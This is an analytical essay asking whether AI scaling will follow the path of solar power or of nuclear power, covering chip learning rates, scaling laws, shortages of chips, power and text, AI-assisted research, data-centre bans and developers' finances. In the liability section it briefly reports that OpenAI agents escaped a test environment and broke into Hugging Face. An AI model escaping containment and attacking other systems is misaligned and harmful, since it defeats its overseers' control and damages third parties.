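A Portuguese auction in August 2020 set a record low price of 1.3 cents per kilowatt-hour for solar electricity, according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020). O'Neill had promised that solar power from space would start at 1.5 cents, in 1970s dollars worth several times as much. Schmidt credits the German and Spanish governments with helping solar panels get that cheap by paying for large numbers of them while they were still among the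 most expensive ways to generate electricity.

### Which parts of AI resemble solar panels?

Software is even easier to copy than a solar panel. Once a developer has trained a model, another copy costs almost nothing to make and works exactly like the first. Chips are physical, but factories make them in large numbers through many repeated steps.

We can roughly estimate a learning rate for AI chips from Epoch AI's figures. The computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If cumulative sales grew at the same pace, they doubled 1.32 times a year. Meanwhile the cost of a given amount of performance fell each year to 1/1.49, or 67%, of its previous level. The cost after each doubling was therefore

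0.67^(1/1.32) ≈ 0.74

of what it had been, a learning rate of about 26%. Sales grew faster than this in 2023, so the true figure may be nearer 20%. The estimate counts a faster chip as more output, which makes it an imperfect match for a learning rate based on identical units, but it puts AI chips close to ordinary manufactured goods and nowhere near reactors.

Data centres look more like reactors. A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and builders must adapt each one to local conditions. But servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning and running such a site. If everything else doubled in price, the total would rise by 40%, which one year's improvement in chips would more than offset. Builders can also finish a gigawatt site in about two years, compared with up to a decade for an American reactor, so they can apply what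 they learn to later sites much sooner.

Chip factories are also large site-built projects, but each one spreads its cost over a huge number of identical chips. The kind of bottleneck that McNerney and colleagues describe may be a more immediate worry. Memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026. Memory could be improving more slowly than the other components, though a shortage could also have raised its share.

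Fitting a model into a particular company's systems may be the part of AI least like solar power. This work can be as specific to the customer as renovating an old building, and cheaper chips do little to reduce it.

### Is the frontier repeating the nuclear pattern?

The price of a fixed level of AI ability, the closest equivalent to the price of a kilowatt-hour, has fallen steeply. A sceptic can still argue that leading models are following the path of American reactors, with each generation costing more than the last. The usual reply is that more expensive models can do more, unlike more expensive reactors, which supplied the same electricity. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities supports this. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length.

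I think the reply defeats the simple version of the nuclear comparison, but it leaves the sceptic with a good argument about money.

 

If each 14-point gain in the index at the frontier keeps requiring 3.5 times as much spending on training, a 28-point gain will require 12 times as much and a 42-point gain 43 times as much. The index has no natural unit, so the next 14 points might be worth far more or far less to customers than the last 14.

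A leading model also has much less time than a reactor to earn back its cost. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halved within 12 weeks and fell by 96% in a year, mainly because rivals released better models. Developers withdrew models after a median of 16 months, whereas reactors can run for decades. The market grew about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year, so the median model still on sale after that year was earning about as much as before. If the market stopped growing, a model's revenue would fall with its share. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, and large companies with long contracts probably switch more slowly.

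The falling price also depends partly on the rising cost. Distillation uses large, expensive models to train smaller ones, so if nobody paid for larger models, the price of a given ability might fall more slowly. It would probably still fall, since chips and other methods would keep improving.

Frontier AI is more like fusion research than nuclear power in that each advance has tended to need a bigger and more expensive machine. But fusion researchers had nothing to sell until a machine worked well enough to power a grid, while AI developers who can't afford the next model can still sell the abilities they already have, at a lower cost each year.

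## Could physical limits stop AI scaling?

Even a well-funded developer needs chips, electricity, training text and time to build a larger model, and any of these could run short. If none does, scaling laws still imply that each further gain will take a multiple of the inputs that produced the last one. Fusion machines and Moon rockets became enormous for a similar reason.

### The scaling-law formula

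Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, researchers score the model by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. This average is called the loss, or log-perplexity. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11.

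A common form of the scaling law is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

- L is the loss on text that the model has not seen.
- E is the irreducible error, which would remain even for a perfect predictor because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and A / N^α is the error that comes from the model being too small.
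- D is the number of training tokens, and B / D^β is the error that comes from too little text.
- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula in 2022 and got E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The computing power needed for training, C, is roughly proportional to N × D. If a developer raises N and D in the best proportion, the reducible error, L − E, falls as C^(−k), where k = αβ / (α + β), or about 0.15. OpenAI researchers got an exponent of only about 0.05 in 2020, partly because they did not separate out the irreducible error.

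With an exponent of 0.05, a developer who wants to cut the reducible error by 10% has to multiply computing power by x, where x^(−0.05) = 0.9. That gives

x = 0.9^(−20) ≈ 8.2.

| Cut in reducible error | Computing power needed, exponent 0.05 | Computing power needed, exponent 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 times | 2 times |
| 25% | 315 times | 7 times |
| 50% | 1 million times | 100 times |

The exponent therefore matters a great deal, and it depends on the data and the training method. The largest training runs are growing fivefold a year, so an eightfold increase takes about 16 months. At that pace, halving the error at the lower exponent would take more than eight years.

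### What a small gain is worth

Each extra 2.4 kilometres per second of velocity change doubles a rocket's launch mass, and a fusion machine with a tenth of the confinement it needs must be about 32 times larger in volume to make up the shortfall. In theory, AI's diminishing returns look at least as steep.

However, developers can still sell a language model that performs worse than they hoped, whereas a rocket that reaches only 90% of orbital speed falls back to Earth.

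A small rise in accuracy can also make a new kind of work possible, because it can have a large effect on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such tasks. At 99.5% it will finish 61%, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%. Real AI agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so this example exaggerates how fragile they are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by how long the tasks they can complete would take people. On its original chart that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

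This also makes abilities hard to forecast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Engineers can calculate the speed a spacecraft needs to reach the Moon, but there is no similar calculation for the loss a model needs to run a company's accounts.

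### Which inputs could run short?

Chips are the easiest input to count. New computing capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, ship in large numbers.

If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year while chip capacity grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the world's chips doubles every year. How long this can go on depends on how large the share is now. In January 2026 the world had the equivalent of over 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit, can do up to about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and I assume that developers get 40% of that in training. The largest training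 run that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. All the world's AI chips together could have done it in about a day.

No company can use all the world's chip capacity, but five cloud companies hold about 71% of it, so one developer could plausibly get 10% of the world total for 100 days. That would have allowed a run ten times the size of Grok 4's. If the largest run's share of world capacity doubles every year, developers will use up this tenfold room to grow in a little over three years, or sooner if they have already done larger runs in secret. On these assumptions, the chip supply would start to limit the largest runs in about 2028 or 2029, and they could then grow only as fast as the supply. At an exponent of 0.05, the reducible error would then fall by 4.5% a year instead of 7.7%, before counting any improvement in methods.

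Memory may already be limiting AI scaling. An AI chip has to fetch the numbers it works on from memory, and it sits idle when they arrive too slowly. Memory accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, so doubling its price would raise that cost by 63%. If chip buyers paid the full increase, it would cancel about 15 months of the recent improvement in performance per dollar. Manufacturers can build more memory factories, but this takes years.

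A shortage of electricity could limit AI scaling at a single site or across a whole grid. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when Epoch AI put it at 80,000 H100 equivalents. By mid-2026 it was about 700,000.

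AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares to New York state's consumption. The chips in the January count needed over 10 GW. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, close to the historical trend, AI will need at least 100 GW by January 2030. That is about the combined capacity of all US nuclear reactors. Engineers know how to generate that much power, but they may not be able to connect it in time, especially where residents object to data centres.

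Human-written training text is the one input that developers cannot manufacture more of. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human writing was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. In the scaling law, the data term B / D^β would then stop falling, however large the model became. But on the 2022 fit, 300 trillion tokens would leave a data term of only about 0.04, compared with an irreducible error of 1.69, so most of the gain from adding text would already have happened. The fit comes from far smaller models, so this is only a rough guide.

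The quality of the text matters too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If this holds for the largest models, running out of text to collect and filter would remove the main source of pretraining progress. But it may well not hold, because the experiments used about a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's computing power, and Patel and Han think large models are less sensitive to poor text. They also argue that better designs mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible. Developers already use text written by AI models to enlarge their datasets, but Patel and Han did not test how well this works.

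Time limits a training run in a less obvious way. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months, according to a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*. A longer run uses the same chips for more calculations, but the developer has to start earlier, with older chips, worse methods and a smaller budget. Suppose these three together improve by a factor of g a year. A run that lasts d years and has to finish on a fixed date then achieves an amount of effective computing proportional to

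d × g^(−d),

which is greatest when d = 1 / ln g. If chips improve 1.5-fold a year, methods threefold and budgets 2.4-fold, g is about 10.8 and the best length is about five months. A developer who was short of chips could train for a year instead, but that would roughly triple the computing power once and could not be repeated every year.

| Input | Latest figure | When it might bind | Likely effect |
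|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | New capacity grows 2.5-fold a year | 2028 to 2029 | Growth of the largest runs halves |
| Memory | 63% of chip component cost | Possibly already | Chips cost more |
| Electricity | Largest site has 946 MW | Around 2030 | Developers spread runs over several sites |
| Human text | About 300 trillion tokens | 2026 to 2032 | Developers rely on AI-written text and other training |
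| Time | Three to four months a run | Already | Developers cannot make up for scarce chips by waiting |

These limits would mostly slow growth, not end it. Money could run out before any of them.

### Projections for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 400 times the size of Grok 4's run. Epoch identified electricity and chips as the tightest constraints, and expected the largest single sites to have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030.

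Construction has kept pace so far, with sites of about 1 GW arriving in 2026, four years earlier than the projection required. Chip supply is also on track. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach the equivalent of nearly 600 million H100s in January 2030. Using 10% of that stock for 100 days would provide almost exactly 2 × 10²⁹ calculations.

Power looks like a tighter limit, because on the efficiency assumption above, such a run would draw at least 10 GW, twice the top of Epoch AI's expected range for one site. Developers would have to connect several sites or accept a longer run. The projection allowed for both, but nobody outside the companies knows how well training across distant sites works at that scale. Nuclear planners in 1975 had also seen a decade of rapid building, so four more years of growth at this rate are far from certain.

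### Did pretraining slow down?

For a long time, outsiders could only guess whether pretraining was still improving at the leading companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own record of its progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. Pachocki argued that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

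In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. The ratio ranges from four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

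Sceptics who said in 2025 that pretraining had stalled were close to right about OpenAI. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differed little in loss, as Don't Worry About the Vase points out. The sceptics were wrong to expect the models' abilities to stall too, because developers had found another way to improve them through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning.

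Whether the steep fall in 2026 continues depends on its cause. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Raschka wants to see the same chart with the computing power used for training on the horizontal axis. Without that, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI is getting more from each calculation or doing more calculations.

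gw offers a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the long-run average is a better guide than the recent rate. From GPT-3.5 to late 2026, loss fell by about 0.05 a year overall, a third of the pace since February. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released its own curve on 4 December. METR's reading, as Techkoll reports it, is that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits gw's explanation fairly well, although the two companies used different test data.

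A sevenfold change in loss also does not mean a sevenfold change in useful progress. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. METR found no matching break in two broad indices of model capability. Epoch AI did find an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, in three of the four capability measures it examined, where progress became two to three times as fast. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

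Even on the cautious reading, progress in pretraining has not stalled. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell more in the ten months after January 2026 than in the three years before.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. AI would then be helping to improve AI, a feedback loop that nuclear power, fusion and spaceflight lacked.

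Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. The estimate measures the share of the work Claude led, not how much faster the company's models improve.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.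 When the calculation included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check why METR thinks AI is the main cause. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread the blogger still adds to, suggests that Anthropic may instead have got a one-off gain from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. If AI assistance had come on top of the gain from reinforcement learning, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has sped up only once.

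I think this is a serious objection to the 80% figure, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not. A one-off gain would leave Anthropic's progress steady at its new rate, while a feedback loop should speed it up further during 2027.

Progress doesn't always accelerate when AI is used to improve AI. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes a year. If each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, an unlimited number would fit into five years. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, because the easiest ideas are found first, progress slows down. Nothing METR has been able to publish shows which case is closer to the truth.

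### Do experiments and hardware still set the pace?

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model to work out how much AI must be helping if it has doubled Anthropic's overall progress. Part of that progress comes from extra computing power, which AI did not speed up. Better methods must therefore be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast. In the model, research speed depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments:

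speed ∝ √(labour × computing power).

If computing power stays the same, making research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from the company's internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure, though workers' impressions are weak evidence.

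The objection has force because, under the same formula, ten times the labour gives only about 3.2 times the research speed, and doubling that speed takes 40 times the original labour. Some economists hold the stricter view that extra labour would achieve almost nothing once experiments became the bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the observed doubling rules out this view, since Anthropic's labour accelerated and its computing power did not. This argument depends on AI having caused the doubling, which nostalgebraist disputes. Davidson still thinks it plausible that a shortage of computing power will slow research later.

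Some methods may also work only at very large scale, so small experiments cannot reveal them. A researcher who thinks ten times faster still has to wait three or four months for a frontier training run to finish. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR reported no sign of bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

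AI also remains weak at parts of research that are hard to check automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its staff to use, and the staff found none of them useful. AI is more promising for improving training datasets, because it can measure each change's effect on a small model.

Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even if the feedback loop fades. Chip factories and power stations would still take years to build, so the computing power for larger models would arrive roughly on its present schedule while software improved faster.

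## Could regulation and public opposition slow AI as they slowed nuclear power?

Computing power for larger models will arrive on schedule only if companies get permission to build the data centres. Governments can slow a technology in four ways: by requiring permission before anyone builds, by changing the rules during construction, by making companies pay for harm, and by tightening all three after a public accident. AI now faces some version of each, mostly weaker than what nuclear reactors faced, and these constraints affect data centres more than models.

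### Permission to build

Before an American utility could run a reactor, federal regulators had to license that reactor at that site. AI developers need no comparable licence to train a model, though some researchers want one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One proposes requiring developers to show that certain risks stay below a set threshold, a standard principle of nuclear safety. If a government applied this requirement to training runs, it would create something close to a reactor licence.

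Data centres already need permits for land, air and water, and usually a grid connection, and opponents can contest each one. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reports more than 300 temporary or permanent bans since 2023, most of them from 2026. In August, Independence County in Arkansas banned data centres until the end of 2031 to protect its water supply, although it had no specific proposal to consider, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). New York's governor paused environmental permits in July for all projects of 50 megawatts or more, according to *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, by the cooling company Iceotope. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found other states hesitant to copy New York, though most had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

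The amount of construction this has prevented is harder to estimate. Data Center Watch, which tracks the opposition, counted 75 projects worth $130 billion that local groups blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*) and 45 worth $68 billion in the second (TechSpot, 2026, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*). A one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion up front, so these projects total roughly 5 GW, or more if the announced prices exclude the chips.

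The research firm SemiAnalysis, which tracks individual sites, finds less disruption. In October it identified about 21 GW of planned data centres in areas with local bans but expected delays to only three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those three totalled 2.3 GW, compared with the 38 GW the firm expected to come online in 2027. The bans usually did not cover a project's site, did not affect its permit or did not overlap with its timeline.

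Data Center Watch's count includes projects that opponents stopped without a ban, while SemiAnalysis counts the sites in restricted areas that it expects to finish late. SemiAnalysis was also defending its own forecast of rapid building. On either count, local opposition had affected only a small part of American construction by the autumn, but neither count includes the largest restriction, which was in Texas.

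### Rules that change halfway through

In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott called Texas "the epicenter of AI development". In August 2026 he ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the grid and paused new connections. On 21 September he told regulators to stop issuing environmental permits to data centres. The August order could delay about 300 large projects, though it did not cover many others, according to KUT's *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

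Officials did not enforce the permit pause well at first. Two campaign groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The agency then shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications. It returned to normal reviews in mid-November, after about eight weeks (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*).

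Abbott had by then lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to stop new permits until the legislature passes new laws. The legislature's regular session runs from 12 January to 31 May 2027, so a second pause could last much longer than the first.

Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, expect the United States to add 62.2 GW of data centre capacity in 2028. Texas accounts for about 18 GW, close to 30% of the total, and developers have not yet started building most of the national capacity. To estimate the largest effect a new pause could have, we can assume that every Texas project still needs a permit, that developers would otherwise have finished the projects at an even pace through the year, and that each project slips by the full length of the pause.

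| Length of pause | Capacity that slips into 2029 | Share of US additions in 2028 | Setback at current growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months, to the end of the session | 6 GW | 10% | 1.3 months |
| 7 months, to late summer | 10.5 GW | 17% | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 18 GW | 29% | 4.5 months |

The last column is based on the assumption that new computing capacity would otherwise keep growing 2.5-fold a year. World nuclear capacity fell nine-tenths short of its 1975 forecast. Even a shortfall that large in new computing capacity would equal about two and a half years of growth at this rate. A single pause therefore delays AI developers by months. Restrictions would have to hold down the growth rate for years to do as much damage to AI as nuclear power suffered.

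Data centres also take less time to build than reactors, so rules are less likely to change during construction. If a state rewrote its rules every four years, a reactor that took ten years to build would face two or three sets of changes, while a data centre that took two years would face one at most. By November, builders had started work on roughly three-quarters of the 33.8 GW of data-centre capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states.

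Many politicians would let data center construction continue on stricter terms, such as making developers pay for grid upgrades or use less water. Because servers account for most of a data center's cost, terms that raised every other cost by 10% would add only about 4% to the total. The rules for nuclear power, by contrast, applied to the construction work that made up most of a reactor's cost.

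A pause could even help developers if it ended in clear and stable rules, since constantly changing rules did much of the harm to reactor projects. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that officials have to use a moratorium to gather data and bring companies, legislators and residents together. Regulation and physical shortages are sometimes hard to separate. SemiAnalysis reports that one Oracle site slipped to 2029 because it had no gas pipeline and then ran into burdensome regulation.

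### Public opinion

Voters in both parties oppose data centres near their homes. In an August poll of 1,200 registered Texas voters, 57% opposed a data centre in their community and 30% supported one (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 questions about data centres, and backed some restriction or ban in the vast majority. Among 20 nominees for governor in ten states with large building plans, Barkin and colleagues found nine who wanted to pause new construction and 11 who wanted to impose conditions, with both parties split about evenly.

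It is less clear that the issue of data centres decides elections. Bickerton cites an analysis in which members of Congress who supported data centres were more likely to lose their seats than those who opposed them, but a national swing between the parties could produce the same pattern. Before the vote, Data Center Watch had seen only limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently determined results.

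Much of the opposition is to data centers rather than AI itself. Texans worried about grid stability, pollution from new gas generators and scarce water. Lee (2026), in *Abbott slaps halt on Texas data center permits*, adds that alarm grew after developers began choosing rural land far from cities. Companies can answer some of these objections by paying more or using less water.

Many people are also uneasy about AI itself. In October the polling partnership AP-NORC published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). People who hold that view may support limits on AI, and lower electricity bills are unlikely to change their minds.

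### Liability

Nuclear liability law often makes the operator responsible for an accident, limits what the operator has to pay, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. The limit protected utilities from their largest financial risk. AI companies have no comparable limit on liability, so in principle courts could constrain AI companies more than they constrained utilities.

A lawsuit in California is an early test of whether regulation could slow AI. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026,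 *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This defence may help OpenAI in court but could hurt the industry, because if every laboratory has the problem, other states could follow an order against OpenAI with similar orders against its competitors.

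The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has opened its own inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Investigations like these take a long time, and neither has so far stopped a company from training or releasing a model.

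### Rivalry between countries

National governments have a reason to hold back from regulating AI, because each fears that limits would help its rivals. In early November President Trump said he did not mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

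Britain hopes to reduce this fear through an international agreement. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, and will pursue it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain remains without a dedicated one for now.

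China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the Chinese outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If China follows through, American politicians will find it harder to argue that any limit would hand China the lead. But a new law might not slow Chinese developers, and the announcement leaves open how strict the standards will be.

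Rivalry with China gives AI less protection from local decisions than from national ones. The Cold War did not save the American reactor programme, partly because utilities answered to state commissions as well as to the federal government. Local officials deciding whether to approve a data centre answer to residents who worry about their water supply, and these officials may care much less about competition with China.

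### Limits of the nuclear comparison

Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of physical objects, and governments controlled the technology from the start. AI is software with uses across the economy, and private companies lead its development. Hatz adds that governments have no shared view of AI's dangers comparable to their reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima.

Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because we can learn from the reasons a nuclear policy would not work for AI. But most of the works in the review concern weapons, treaties and international bodies. Only one of its four groups covers domestic safety rules, and the works in that group mainly discuss how to make AI safe, so they offer little evidence about how much such rules would slow development.

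Regulators have much less control over AI than over nuclear power because trained models can be copied. When a regulator shuts a reactor, the local grid loses its electricity, but a trained model can run in any data centre with suitable chips, so a company that cannot build one in Texas can serve Texans from another state or country. If someone publishes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), no regulator can recall them, a problem with no direct parallel in nuclear technology.

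Copying does much less to protect the next generation of models from regulation, because training one requires a huge number of chips in buildings that everyone can see. Five cloud companies hold most of the world's AI computing capacity, so regulators would have few companies to watch. Several works that Hatz reviews therefore propose controlling chips much as governments control uranium, although chips would be harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Regulators could probably delay the abilities forecast for future models, but they would struggle to remove abilities that people can already download.

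### What a serious accident could change

The incidents of 2026 did little to slow AI development. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear regulator issued no operating licences for ten months. OpenAI needed no licence from an American regulator, and it released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in. Data centre construction also continued. In October, *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) estimated that 60 GW of capacity was under construction, including more than 24 GW at an advanced stage and due for delivery in 2027.

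The break-in is a weak guide to what would follow a worse accident, because its main victim was a company. Voters and politicians would probably react much more strongly if an AI system killed people or cut off a city's electricity. What governments will consider has changed suddenly before. Hatz explains that between 1944 and 1951, leading figures seriously discussed handing control of nuclear technology to an international organisation, an idea that would normally have seemed naive. The plans failed as the Cold War set in, so even an enormous shock may produce no international agreement.

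A country can tighten its own rules without such an agreement. Texas went from trying to attract data centres to freezing their permits in ten months, even though no major AI accident had happened there. Abbott, Bonta and the Federal Trade Commission relied on powers they already had. After a fatal accident, other officials could use similar powers within days. Legislators could then require a licence for each large training run, which would give AI the kind of regulator that reactors had.

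How long restrictions on AI lasted after an accident might depend on how the industry was doing at the time. When the Three Mile Island accident happened, utilities were already cancelling reactors, most often because they expected less demand for electricity. AI companies with plenty of paying customers would have the money and a strong reason to meet stricter rules, but companies already short of revenue might cancel their projects, as the utilities did.

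## Will demand for AI keep pace with what is being built?

American utilities cancelled many reactors because demand for electricity grew more slowly than planners had expected. AI developers could make the same mistake much faster. They sign contracts for computing power years before they know what customers will pay for it. Their revenue has grown far faster than electricity sales ever did, but they need several more years of rapid growth to pay for these contracts.

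### What AI developers earn and owe

Anthropic published detailed accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

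The loss makes the business look weaker than it is. It includes about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, Anthropic had an operating margin of 15%. Its operations also brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of the year, according to the research firm Sacra.

Anthropic's spending commitments are the greater risk. In a filing on 2 November, the company disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing, and eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion in an amendment. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing.

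Some of these contracts are much stricter than others. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276 billion for capacity, due only as they deliver it but owed even if Anthropic doesn't use it (Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). But either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel their $1.25-billion-a-month agreement with 90 days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors.

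Anthropic's customers have made no promises on that scale. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst describes the revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Many customers could therefore leave long before the company's obligations end in 2045.

OpenAI's plans have been even larger relative to its sales. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. A few months later OpenAI gave investors a lower target of about $600 billion in computing spending by 2030. In projections that had leaked by May 2026, the company did not expect its income to cover its running costs and investment until after 2030. Investors had nevertheless put in $122 billion in March 2026.

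### Can Anthropic pay for what it has ordered?

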